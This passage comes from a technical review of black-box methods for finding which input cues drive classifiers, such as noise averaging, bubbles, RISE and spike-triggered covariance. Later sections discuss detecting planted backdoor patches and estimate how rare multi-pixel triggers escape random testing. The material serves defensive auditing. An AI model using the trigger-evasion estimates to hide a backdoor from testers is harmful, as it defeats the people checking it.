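provided the window is symmetrical. The observer therefore behaves like one who sees only the window centres and weights them with the template *b* ∗ (*T* ∘ *I*_X). Averaging the centres over the trials answered "X" recovers this template, much as averaging Gaussian noise does, as long as no single point has a large influence. When the picture is Y, the trials answered "Y" give −*b* ∗ (*T* ∘ *I*_Y), with a minus sign because the observer answers "Y" when *s* is low. Pooling the correct trials for both pictures adds these two results, which produces the difference *I*_X − *I*_Y.

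The second blur arises because the experimenter adds up whole windows, not just their centres. Dividing by the sum of all masks changes little, since the windows fall evenly over the picture.

The difference *I*_X − *I*_Y is also the ideal template for telling the pictures apart in white noise, so the map is the observer's template multiplied by the ideal one. The map is above the baseline where the two templates have the same sign, and below it where they have opposite signs and the observer's weight favours the wrong answer. The product is zero where the pictures are identical, whatever the observer's weight.

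Together, the two blurs equal one Gaussian blur √2 times as wide as the window. Muzellec and colleagues used windows with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, so a single influential pixel would become a blob about 67 pixels wide at half its peak value. A tester could locate a small date stamp with these windows but couldn't make out its shape.

Murray and Gold's derivation holds for many kinds of mask, because bubbles differ from ordinary reverse correlation in multiplying the picture by noise instead of adding noise to it. They suggest multiplying each pixel by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The whole picture would stay visible, and the map would still give the same information about a linear observer.

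### An observer with four inputs

A small example shows what the multiplication removes. Suppose an observer's input has four values, and the observer adds the first two and answers "X" if the sum is at least 0.5. Location 2 has the value 1 in both pictures, so it doesn't help tell them apart, but the observer uses it anyway.

In the added-noise experiment, each value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. In the bubbles experiment, each location is visible on half the trials, independently of the others, and counts as zero when hidden. Each window covers exactly one location, so there is no blur. The table shows the expected results.

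| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture Y | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Observer's template | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification image from added noise | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bubbles map, both pictures pooled | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bubbles map, picture X only | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Bubbles map, picture Y only | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

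Added noise gives locations 1 and 2 equal weight, as the observer does, but the pooled bubbles map marks only location 1. Seeing location 2 makes the observer more likely to answer "X" whichever picture is behind the mask. Accuracy therefore rises from 75% to 100% on X and falls from 75% to 50% on Y. The average stays at 75%, as it does for the two locations the observer ignores.

The classifier that takes a date stamp as evidence for "dog" can behave the same way. If the tester's dog picture has a stamp and the cat picture doesn't, opening a window on the stamp makes the correct answer more likely, and the map shows a peak. If only the cat picture has a stamp, the map shows a dip, which is easy to overlook when searching for helpful regions. If both have one, the effects cancel. If neither has one, the windows reveal an empty corner, but added noise can still brighten that corner and change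 the answer.

A tester who doesn't know about the stamps can't arrange the favourable pairing on purpose. Test pictures from the same collection as the training data make that pairing more likely, because the stamps still appear with the dogs there. A balanced collection, which a tester might prefer for other reasons, makes the pooled map less likely to expose the stamp.

Which features help an observer also depends on the alternatives the observer must choose between. Smith and colleagues included neutral faces partly because observers who only had to tell happy faces from fearful ones might have relied on the mouth alone. The eyes could then have been missing from the map even though they differ between the two expressions.

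### Can division recover the rest of the template?

Gosselin and Schyns distinguish three kinds of information. *Represented* information is the features in a classification image, *available* information is what an ideal observer would use, and *potent* information is what a bubbles map shows. They propose that potent information is the overlap of the other two. In the four-location example, the observer represents locations 1 and 2, and locations 1 and 3 are available in the pictures, so only location 1 is potent.

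Murray and Gold's formula defines this overlap exactly for linear observers, as the product of the two templates. Because of this formula, they called bubbles superfluous for such observers. Anyone who has the classification image and the two pictures can calculate the bubbles map for any window size, but the map is not enough to calculate the classification image.

Gosselin and Schyns replied that it is enough in all interesting cases. *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (Murray and Gold, 2004) summarises their argument that windows one pixel wide would remove the blur, and that dividing the map by *I*_X − *I*_Y would then leave the template, except where the difference is exactly zero. Murray and Gold add that the experimenter must first subtract *u*, which is easy to calculate. Nobody had run an experiment with such small windows, but Murray and Gold accept that a computer could partly undo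 the blur from larger ones, though this would make the fine detail noisier.

Their main objection is that people often respond to places where the pictures do not differ. They list irrelevant landmarks in alignment tasks, illusory contours in shape tasks, places people were cued to ignore, and moments before and after the signal. People also tend to use the area around an informative region, probably because they are unsure exactly where it is. In the four-location example, the division gives the correct relative weights for locations 1 and 3, but at location 2 it is zero divided by zero.

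Division also fails where the pictures barely differ. Suppose a point is visible on 5,000 trials and the observer is right on 75% of them. The standard error of *B* at that point is then about 0.6 percentage points. Dividing by a difference of 2 reduces the error to 0.3, but dividing by a difference of 0.02 increases it to about 31. Since errors shrink only with the square root of the number of trials, the second estimate would need 10,000 times as many trials to be as precise as the first. Murray and Gold are right on the narrow question, because the proposed correction is least reliable for cues that carry little information about the right answer.

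Gosselin and Schyns also objected that a linear observer is too simple a model of how people categorise what they see. Murray and Gold answered that many nonlinear systems are nearly linear over a narrow range of stimuli, and that the model's input need not be pixels. But they had already conceded that nobody knew what bubbles recover from a nonlinear observer, and their own example shows that the overlap rule can fail. In a task like Ahumada's, where people judge whether two halves of a line are level, one half may look the same in every picture. That half contains no information on its own, but seeing it makes the other half easier to judge. Windows that reveal it could therefore raise accuracy, and it would appear in the map.

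### Keeping the pictures or the answers separate

Pooling the correct trials for both pictures causes the cancellation at location 2, and the tester can avoid it by using the same data to make a separate map for each picture. Murray and Gold's derivation gives *b* ∗ (*T* ∘ *I*_X) for picture X alone, which includes every influential location where X is not blank. In the last two rows of the table, the map for X rises at location 2 and the map for Y falls there. Accuracy on X is the proportion of "X" answers, so a tester can make these maps without knowing which answers are correct.

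Researchers already sort masks by responses that are neither right nor wrong. *The dual nature of the human face* describes an experiment that used windows on 300 computer-generated faces to find what pushes people towards judging a face more or less trustworthy, or more or less dominant. Smith and colleagues sorted masks by brain activity. They scanned two people and, for each small volume of the brain, subtracted the masks that came before weak activity from those that came before strong activity. In one person, three regions responded to the mouths of fearful faces, although the eyes were what helped people recognise fear. The analysis found no such regions in the other person, so the result is weak evidence about brains in general, but it shows that this kind of sorting can pick up features that do not improve accuracy. With a classifier, the tester can weight each mask by the score for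 a label, as in RISE, a masking method for neural networks.

Sorting by answers does not help where a picture is blank, because a window there reveals nothing. Murray and Gold point out that people who judged the shape of an illusory square used the empty gaps between its corners.

### Choosing a method

Murray and Gold generally prefer added noise to bubbles, partly because windows can change the strategy they are supposed to measure. Noise is also useful for finding hidden cues because it can resemble a cue that is missing from the test pictures. It also gives finer spatial detail.

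Bubbles are the natural choice for finding what allows a system to succeed. Researchers who study faces still use them for this, including Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues (2026) in *The eyes are central to face detection*.

Windows can also expose a cue so strong that added noise almost never changes the answer. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" whenever the average brightness of a corner is above 0.5, on a scale where the grey cover is 0 and the date stamp is 1. If the noise changes that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will push a stamped corner below the threshold about once in 3.5 million trials. The classification image would therefore be blank after any realistic number of trials, but covering the stamp changes the answer every time. To find the cue with added noise, the tester would need much stronger noise or a picture in which the corner is already close to the threshold.

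## What did these methods find in neural networks?

Averaging noise has exposed cues that researchers planted in small image classifiers, but the resulting maps poorly describe how even a simple classifier sorts real pictures. Random masking has done better on individual pictures and recordings, though it takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network for each one.

### Digits from pure noise

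Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network, which scans pictures with banks of small filters, on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of new digits correctly. They then gave it a million pictures of white noise and averaged the pictures it put in each class. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like those digits. The network labelled nine of the ten averages correctly, but called the average for 8 a 2.

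To measure how much information the maps held, the researchers used them as a classifier. Each map served as the template for its class, and each test digit was assigned to the class whose template scored highest. They did the same with the maps of a logistic regression, which has one template per class. Random guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Templates | Digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network's maps, white noise | 25.8% |
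| Convolutional network's maps, noise built from 250 components | 35.5% |
| Logistic regression's maps, white noise | 47.6% |
| Average training picture of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's true weights | 83.8% |

The logistic regression's maps scored almost twice as well as the convolutional network's maps, even though only the network's maps looked like digits. A map's resemblance to its class therefore does not prove that it is accurate. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. White-noise maps scored 23.7% without resembling the classes. Noise built from patterns in the photographs made the maps look more like the classes but lowered the score to 21.7%.

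A high score does not prove accuracy either. The average training pictures scored 63.1%, although they contain no information about any network.

Borji and Lin also blended the convolutional network's maps with real digits to test whether a map could shift the network's answer towards the map's class. With equal parts map and digit, the network chose the map's class 10.2% of the time, barely above chance. With 80% map, it did so 21% of the time. When the average training image of a digit replaced the map, the figures were 28% for the equal blend and 99% for the 80% blend. The maps capture something about how the network classifies noise, but they have little influence on how it classifies digits.

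### Why the maps missed known weights

The logistic regression is a useful check because its templates are directly visible. Sampling error was probably not the main reason its maps fell short. If a million pictures divide evenly among ten classes, each map averages 100,000 of them, which leaves negligible noise across 784 pixels.

A bigger problem is the choice among ten classes. Let *T_k* be the template for class *k*, and *p_k* the share of noise pictures that the model puts in that class. For Gaussian noise with variance *σ*², Stein's lemma gives the expected map:

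E[*M_k*] = (*σ*²/*p_k*) · Σ_j *c_kj*(*T_k* − *T_j*).

A small change in the noise can alter the answer only when two classes are nearly tied for the highest score, and *c_kj* measures how often this happens for classes *k* and *j*. The map for 3 is therefore a mixture of the differences between the template for 3 and the templates for the other classes, and is not proportional to the template for 3 itself.

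Subtracting another class's template can leave the ranking of the classes unchanged. Suppose the network classifies nearly all the noise as 8. The map for 8 is then close to zero, and each other map is close to a multiple of *T_k* − *T*_8. If the multiples were equal, the maps would rank the classes exactly as the templates do.

But the multiple is larger for a class that the model rarely chooses, because the model chooses it only when the noise is more extreme. In a two-way choice, the noise pictures assigned to a class lie on average 1.5 standard deviations along the template if the class receives 16% of the pictures, and 3.4 if it receives 0.1%. Suppose the templates score a digit 4 for class 5, 3 for class 3 and 1 for class 8, so the model classifies it as a 5. If the multiple is 1 for class 5 and 2 for class 3, the maps score it 1 × (4 − 1) = 3 for class 5 and 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 for class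 3, so they classify it as a 3.

Networks can divide their responses very unevenly among classes. The convolutional network put most of the white noise in class 8, and two other networks put none of it in class 1, so they had no map for that class. In a test on pictures of clothing, with noise built from 250 components, a network labelled 484,047 of the million pictures as bags and three as sandals. The sampling error in the average of the three sandal pictures is about 400 times as large as in the average for bags.

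The maps also lack the constant that a logistic regression adds to each class's score. This may explain why the true weights alone scored 83.8% while the full model scored 92.5%.

A tester who can read the model's probabilities avoids these problems by solving equations instead of averaging. But averaging works well on a unit that simply adds up pixels. Borji and Lin averaged noise according to the responses of single neurons in a network's first layer and recovered the filters that training had produced, though they had to read activations to do it.

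### Large image classifiers

The results were much weaker for seven networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For this test, Borji and Lin used noise built from patterns in CIFAR-10 photographs instead of white noise. They fed it in at 32 by 32 pixels, although the networks had learned from pictures of 224 by 224.

The best maps, from the network ResNet-152, labelled 0.18% of 50,000 photographs correctly, or 90 photographs compared with the 50 expected from guessing. ResNet-152 put none of the million noise pictures in 564 of its classes. Two other networks put every noise picture in a single class, so there was nothing to compare. Borji and Lin expect better results from more pictures at the right size, but this experiment doesn't show how much better.

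### Planted patches

In their most relevant test, Borji and Lin planted hidden cues in the training data. They stamped a small x in the top left corner of half the training zeros and relabelled those pictures as ones. For a second network, they stamped a c-shape in the top right corner of half the eights and relabelled them as nines. The networks read ordinary digits almost perfectly but misread every stamped zero or eight in the test set, so accuracy on ordinary digits alone would not have revealed the problem. The noise maps showed a strong spot where each patch had been. Maps for a CIFAR-10 network that had learned to classify birds with an H-shaped patch as cats also showed a strong spot at the patch's location.

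The researchers compared this with a white-box method that averages the gradient of the network's error over the training pictures. That method also showed the patch, but more faintly.

This is good evidence that noise can reveal a cue that nobody specified in advance. It is limited evidence of how well the method detects cues in general, because these patches were easy to find. Each had a fixed shape and position, and the corners of digit images are normally blank. Borji and Lin judged the maps by eye, knew where to look and had maps from clean networks for comparison. They did not count how often equally strong spots appear where nobody planted a patch.

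### Faces

Adding noise to a suitable picture can work better than using noise alone. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) started with a face halfway between the average male and average female faces, which kept the answers close to evenly split. They added noise made of 4,092 small wave patterns and had networks and people classify each face as male or female. VGG-Face, a network first trained to recognise individuals, classified 20,000 noisy faces, and sixteen people classified 1,000 each.

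VGG-Face's classification image correlated 0.73 with the people's. The classification image from AlexNet, which was first trained to classify objects in photographs, correlated −0.04 with theirs. A third network, with VGG-Face's architecture but trained on objects, also differed from people, which suggests that the training mattered more than the architecture.

Song and colleagues report that agreement between people and VGG-Face was strong for coarse patterns (0.87) and weak for the finest ones (0.11). Some of this drop may be sampling error. The coarsest scale had 12 wave patterns and the finest had 3,072, so the researchers had to estimate 256 times as many weights from the same trials.

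Song and colleagues also used the maps to classify 26,902 real faces. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between male and female scores corresponds to about 79% accuracy for VGG-Face's map and about 43% for AlexNet's. The second figure is worse than guessing, although AlexNet itself had judged faces with 89% accuracy. They conclude that AlexNet relied on completely different information, but the map's poor accuracy may instead mean that it describes AlexNet badly. Testing whether the map predicted AlexNet's answers to new noisy faces would have helped to separate these explanations.

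### Voices

In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024) used noise to find out how classifiers recognise a tired voice. They had developed the technique on three other systems: a convolutional network that reads digits, a support vector machine that separates speech from music, and a random forest that identifies sleep stages from physiological recordings. (A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.) One variant of the technique multiplies the input by random bubbles, and the other adds noise to it. The input can be training examples or, when those are unavailable, generated noise.

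The technique separates *discriminative* information, the parts of the input that most affect the decision, from *represented* information, the features most typical of each class. For a classifier that tells 3 from 8, the strokes that close the loops on the left would be discriminative, while the represented information could include the whole outline of an 8. This resembles Gosselin and Schyns's distinction between potent and represented information. However, studies use these labels inconsistently. The voice study sorts noise by the classifier's answer and calls the resulting map discriminative, but Thoret and colleagues had previously called this kind of map represented.

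In the voice study, 22 women read aloud from a novel before and after two nights of at most three hours' sleep each. The researchers described each 15-second clip with 22,528 numbers recording how the sound's energy varies over time and across frequencies, then compressed these to 30 components for a separate classifier for each woman. These individual classifiers were right 86% of the time on average. A classifier for the whole group reached 77% on clips drawn at random from all the women, but only 56% on a woman whose voice it had not been trained on.

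Thoret and colleagues then gave each classifier between 9,800 and 20,000 noise patterns and subtracted the average of the patterns it labeled "before" from the average of those it labeled "after". The resulting maps differed greatly between women. Some classifiers took a flatter rhythm as a sign of sleep loss, as earlier research would suggest, while others took a livelier one. A second group of cues concerned timbre, which the researchers tentatively link to inflammation of the throat and nose.

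To check the maps, the researchers trained each classifier 50 times on different selections of clips. The 50 maps for one woman correlated 0.91 with each other on average, compared with 0.20 for the group classifier. A shortage of noise patterns is unlikely to explain the low figure. By the trial formula, 9,800 patterns would produce a map that correlates 0.98 with the template of a linear classifier with 250 inputs, the number the group classifier used. The group classifiers must either have learned different rules each time or have responded in ways that one template cannot describe. High agreement between maps is reassuring but doesn't prove they are accurate, since all 50 can share the same error.

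The maps also describe the classifiers, which may have learned more than the effects of sleep loss. The same kind of classifier could often distinguish two sessions recorded on the same day, though less accurately than it distinguished sessions from before and after the short nights.

### Random masks weighted by a score

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*, is a close relative of bubbles. It draws a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones at random, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the picture by it. About half the picture stays visible. After *N* masks *W_i*, the importance of point *x* in picture *I* is

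*S*(*x*) = (1/(*pN*)) · Σ_i *f*(*I* ∘ *W_i*) *W_i*(*x*),

where *f* is the model's score for a chosen label and *p* is the chance that a grid cell is open, here one half. As in a bubbles map, a point that makes no difference gets the average score, not zero. But RISE makes a separate map for each picture, so opposite effects in two pictures cannot cancel.

RISE divides by the expected number of masks that reveal a point, while bubbles divides by the actual number. With 8,000 masks, dividing by the expected number alone adds random error of about 1% of the average score at each point. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps are noisy, and the bubbles formula would remove this part of the noise with no drawback.

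The researchers compared RISE with three other methods on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Occlusion slides a grey square across the picture and records how the score changes. LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple linear model to the scores. Grad-CAM, a white-box method, combines activations with gradients. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the score curve, so lower is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred picture, and higher is better.

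| Method | Runs per picture | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | about 440 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | one, plus gradients | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both tests and also beat the others on an older network, VGG16, where it used 4,000 masks. But the deletion test may favour RISE, because deleting pixels closely resembles the masking RISE uses to make its map.

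A third test counted how often the most important point on the map lay inside the object that people had marked. On one image collection, RISE scored 87% for VGG16, where the best white-box method scored 80%, and 89% for ResNet-50, where the best scored 91%. This test is a poor guide for finding hidden cues because, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a map that correctly shows a classifier using the road to recognise a car would score worse.

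Individual maps did reveal odd behaviour. In a photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also reported a cow, and RISE traced the mistake to the one black sheep. The researchers suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep. One map is not enough to test that explanation. Finding out whether the classifier generally relies on colour would require maps of many pictures, and mapping a hundred would take 800,000 runs.

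### Speech recognisers

Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, took 100 recorded sentences that a speech recogniser transcribed perfectly and made 1,000 noisy versions of each. Loud noise drowned out the speech except in the bubbles, which here were randomly placed oval gaps in time and frequency. For each word, they marked the points where audibility correlated with correct recognition.

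The researchers tested the maps by adding noise everywhere except at the marked points. With 89% of the speech energy covered, the recogniser still recognised 29% of the target words, compared with 22% when they kept the loudest parts of each word. To their surprise, it could identify the word "actually" from a band between 400 and 3,200 hertz, where the clean recording had little energy. A method based on the assumption that loud sounds matter most would have missed this cue.

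Newer speech recognisers produce a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the sound and the text so far. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) adapted masking to such a model. It hides patches that follow the contours of the sound's energy, instead of ovals of fixed size, and measures how much the probabilities of all possible next pieces change. It also hides earlier pieces of the transcript by setting their internal representations to zero, so that part of the method is white-box.

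Fucci and colleagues compared their method with an improved version of the bubble method in a deletion test where higher scores are better. Their method scored 92.5 and the bubble method scored 65.0. The bubble method used only 1,000 masks against 20,000 because it ran much more slowly, but they report that their method also scored higher when both used 1,000. When they replaced their contoured patches with a regular grid, the score fell only to 90.7, so the shape of the patches explains little of the difference.

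The maps matched known phonetics in places. For "so" they emphasised frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an *s* lies, and for "no" a band near 300 hertz, where the murmur of an *n* lies. They also indicated that the model often predicted "years" from a number it had just written, with no clear focus on any part of the recording.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies apply noise averaging or bubbles to current networks. RISE is still used, mainly as a baseline for comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it with 4,000 masks as a black-box control, to test whether methods that read a network's internals do better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) considers RISE a research tool because it requires so much computation, and warns that random masks may not match realistic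 regions of tissue. RISE has also been adapted to other tasks. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes D-RISE, a 2021 version for systems that locate objects as well as name them.

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) also used white noise, to examine DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, a family of vision models that learn from unlabelled pictures. Their internal features show a spatial pattern even when the input is pure noise, faintly in DINO and strongly in its two successors. On real photographs, a strong pattern can make the features group parts of a picture by the pattern instead of by object. The method is related to noise averaging, but it is white-box because it requires access to the model's internal features.

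No one appears to have published a classification image or bubbles map of a large vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. Petsiuk and colleagues showed in 2018 how to make one. They masked a photograph of a horse and carriage thousands of times and recorded the probability that a captioning model gave to each word, which produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The same procedure would work on any current model that outputs word probabilities, and the same set of masked pictures could be used to map every word of a fixed caption.

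## Which cues does averaging miss?

The patches that Borji and Lin planted always pushed the network towards the same class, so averaging could find them. Averaging misses a cue if its effect changes direction depending on the rest of the input, or if it works only as part of a combination that random noise almost never produces.

### Two cues that have to agree

Suppose a policy reads two cues, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either +1 or −1, and acts when they are equal. A tester sets both at random.

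| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Product *x*₁*x*₂ | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | acts |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | acts |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | does not act |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | does not act |

Whether or not the policy acts, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each +1 on half the trials and −1 on the other half, so their averages are zero. The classification image is therefore blank after any number of trials, although changing either cue alone always changes the output. Averaging measures the mean slope of the response, and here the slope for *x*₁ is positive when *x*₂ is +1 and negative by the same amount when *x*₂ is −1, so the two cancel.

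Averaging the product reveals the rule at once, because *x*₁*x*₂ is +1 whenever the policy acts and −1 whenever it does not.

Ordinary language contains similar rules. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of BERT trained to judge film reviews. The model rated its sentiment at +0.98, and at −0.96 when they hid the word "never". A perfect judge of sentiment would read the sentence as praise when "never" and "fails" are both visible or both hidden, and as criticism when only one is hidden.

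A tester who doesn't know which cues interact has to check every pair. A 784-pixel picture has 306,936 pairs of pixels, or 307,720 second-order terms when the square of each pixel is included. A 224 by 224 colour picture has about 11 billion second-order terms.

The number of extra trials depends on how many pairs matter. Suppose a single pair of ±1 pixels matters, and the policy acts on 55% of trials when they agree and 45% when they differ. After correcting for the number of pairs, a tester needs about 3,700 trials for an 80% chance of detecting that pair. Detecting one equally influential pixel among 784 takes about 2,300, so searching through pairs takes only 60% more trials. But if the policy adds up small contributions from a great many pairs, the tester has to estimate all the weights. Replacing 784 with 307,720 in the earlier trial formula then gives about 2.1 million trials for a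 correlation of 0.9 with the true weights, compared with 5,250 for a first-order template.

Averaging over pairs of cues can also miss a rule. If a policy acts when the product of three cues is +1, each cue and each pair averages to zero. The search would then have to cover triples, and 784 pixels form 80 million of them.

Changing one pixel at a time in a single picture can reveal cues that averaging misses. If the policy always gives the same answer to the same input, 785 queries (the original picture and one change to each pixel) are enough to find both cues in the agreement rule, because changing either one reverses the answer. Averaging over many random pictures removes this evidence. However, the edits show only which pixels matter in that picture.

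### Spike-triggered covariance

Neuroscientists had the same problem with visual cortex cells that respond equally to a pattern and its photographic negative. Samengo and Gollisch (2012) explain in *Spike-triggered covariance* that the standard model of such a cell adds the squared outputs of two filters, which makes the average stimulus before a response exactly zero.

*Spike-triggered covariance* measures how the noise varies instead of averaging it. A spike is the electrical pulse a neuron fires; for a classifier, the answer "dog" can take its place. The analyst collects the noise patterns that led to the response and computes their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. The *eigenvectors* of this matrix are weighted patterns of pixels, also called directions. Each has an *eigenvalue*, which is the variance of the collected noise along that direction.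 If the original noise has variance 1 in every direction, the collected noise also has variance 1 along directions that don't affect the response. A larger or smaller variance marks a direction that does.

With Gaussian values, the agreement rule becomes a policy that acts when *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the same sign. On trials where it acts, *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a covariance of 2/π, or about 0.64. The variance is then 1.64 along *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 0.36 along *x*₁ − *x*₂, because two numbers with the same sign tend to have a large sum and a small difference. Along every direction perpendicular to these two, the variance is 1.

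With limited data, the measured variances along directions the system ignores also scatter around 1. By a standard result on random matrices, a direction stands out only if its variance differs from 1 by more than about √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of pixels and *n* is the number of trials with the response. With 784 pixels, detecting a difference of 0.64 takes about 1,900 such trials, or 3,900 trials in all. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

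The method finds the set of directions that matter, but not the rule that combines them. In the example, it returns a sum and a difference, and the tester still has to work out that the policy compares signs. *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* gives another example, a simulated neuron that added the outputs of two filters after a nonlinear step. The average stimulus was a mixture of the two filters and matched neither, so the paper used the covariance to recover them.

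The standard version also requires Gaussian noise. Samengo and Gollisch extended it to any noise in which all patterns of the same overall strength are equally likely. With this noise, the directions the system ignores still share one variance, but that variance may not be 1. In one of their simulations it was about 0.8, so an analyst looking for variances other than 1 would have flagged every direction.

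Spike-triggered covariance misses some directions even with unlimited data. If the probability of a response rises exponentially along a direction, the noise before a response has a shifted mean but an unchanged variance. Samengo and Gollisch therefore recommend checking the ordinary average as well. Neither analysis detects the three-cue rule. Borji and Lin describe spike-triggered covariance in their study of neural networks, but they used only averaging and left covariance for future work.

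### Patterns that can appear in several places

Many image classifiers recognise a pattern wherever it appears. For example, a detector might scan a row of pixels and respond to a bright pixel immediately to the left of a dark one. A pixel in the middle of the row can help trigger it by being bright, as the left half of the pattern, or dark, as the right half, so these effects cancel in the average. Only the first and last pixels keep any weight, because the first can only be a left half and the last can only be a right half. For a detector of a single bright pixel, the average would instead be equally bright along the whole row, which hides how small the pattern is.

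Second-order analysis still works here because neighbouring pixels tend to have opposite values on trials with a response. If the analyst assumes that position doesn't matter, averaging over all 783 neighbouring pairs in a row of 784 pixels makes the estimate about 28 times as precise as using one pair.

Another remedy is to show the pattern in a known position. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes a technique by Tjan and Nandy that does this and averages the noise from trials where the observer answered wrongly. Noise usually has to cancel the pattern to cause a miss, so the average resembles a negative of the template. The technique needs a stimulus that already contains the pattern, which a tester looking for an unknown cue may not have.

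Averaging also cannot distinguish a policy that accepts either of two patterns from one that adds them together. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin found a way to tell the two apart in *Visual noise reveals category representations*. They showed people a faint white square at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right, and asked only whether it was at the top or the bottom. A person might judge "top" with a single template that puts weight on both upper positions, or with a separate template for each.

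For an observer with two templates, let *a* and *b* measure how well the noisy picture matches the left and right versions of "top". An observer using the best strategy bases the evidence for "top" on log(e^*a* + e^*b*). If the match on the left improves slightly, the evidence increases in proportion to e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*). The better match therefore has more influence. If *a* exceeds *b* by 1, noise on the left counts 2.7 times as much as noise on the right. A single-template observer gives both places equal weight whatever the picture contains.

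Gold and colleagues therefore averaged the noise separately for each position of the square. Pooling the positions would have balanced left and right and hidden the difference. In simulations of 16,000 trials, the single-template observer gave the square's position the same weight as the neighbouring position, while the two-template observer gave it about 2.5 times as much. Four people, tested on 4,000 trials each, also gave it about 2.5 times as much. The two models strongly predicted opposite answers on only 135 trials, and people's answers matched the two-template model on 113 of them.

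The same analysis gave a less clear result when people judged the width of stripes that could tilt either way. The weights again depended on which tilt was present, which rules out a single template, but the two-template model predicted individual answers only slightly better. It also predicted that people would respond to a wider range of widths and tilts than they did. Sorting noise by the signal present can rule out a single template without showing what the observer uses instead. The method also depends on the signals the experimenter chose. If a classifier accepts a date stamp in either upper corner, the tester needs pictures with stamps in each corner to sort the noise by corner.

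### Rare combinations

Suppose a hidden trigger is a specific pattern of black and white across 20 particular pixels. If each pixel is black or white with equal probability, a random picture contains the trigger with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The chance of missing it in *n* pictures is (1 − 1/2²⁰)^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3.1 million pictures.

This is easy for a small picture and a fast network, taking about six minutes at the speed Borji and Lin achieved. But each extra pixel in the trigger doubles the time, so a 30-pixel trigger takes four and a half days and a 40-pixel trigger takes twelve and a half years.

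The tester must also notice the trigger when it appears. If the trigger causes an output that never occurs otherwise, one appearance is enough. The tester can keep that picture, change its 784 pixels one at a time and see which changes stop the response. Averaging would need about 14 appearances, or 15 million random pictures, before the trigger's pixels were likely to stand out. If the trigger causes a common output, such as the "dog" label that half the random pictures already receive, averaging is impractical. The trigger shifts the average at each of its pixels by about one part in a million, and a shift that small reaches four standard errors only after 18 trillion pictures.

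If *n* random stimuli produce no unusual output, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of such outputs is below about 3/*n* for that kind of stimulus. A million trials without an unusual output make it unlikely that there is a trigger requiring specific values of 18 or fewer binary features, and a billion trials raise that number only to 28. This bound doesn't measure how often a trigger occurs in use, because a logo supplies all its pixels at once and someone who knows the trigger can present it every time.

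If the tester has a picture that contains the trigger, hiding parts of that picture can be much more efficient than waiting for random noise to produce the trigger. If each of the trigger's 20 pixels independently stays visible 90% of the time, the whole trigger survives in 12% of the masked pictures. If each stays visible half the time, the trigger survives in only one in 1,048,576, which is no better than random noise. Methods such as RISE mask pictures in grid cells, which hide neighbouring pixels together, so a compact trigger survives more often.

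### Searching for a few interactions

A tester who cannot check every combination of cues can assume that only a few combinations matter. Several recent methods for language models make this assumption. They hide different sets of words or larger pieces of one input, record the score each time, and then describe the score as a sum of contributions from single words and from combinations.

One way to write this sum is a *Fourier expansion*. If *x_i* is +1 when word *i* is visible and −1 when it is hidden, the score is

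*f*(*x*) = Σ_*S* *F*(*S*) · Π_{*i* in *S*} *x_i*,

where *S* runs over all sets of words and *F*(*S*) is the weight of each set. The *Möbius expansion* instead adds a set's weight only when all its words are visible. The agreement rule has a single Fourier term, the product *x*₁*x*₂. A rule that responds only when 20 words are all visible has a single Möbius term but 1,048,576 Fourier terms, each with a weight of about one in a million. Whether "only a few interactions matter" is true of a policy therefore depends on the expansion.

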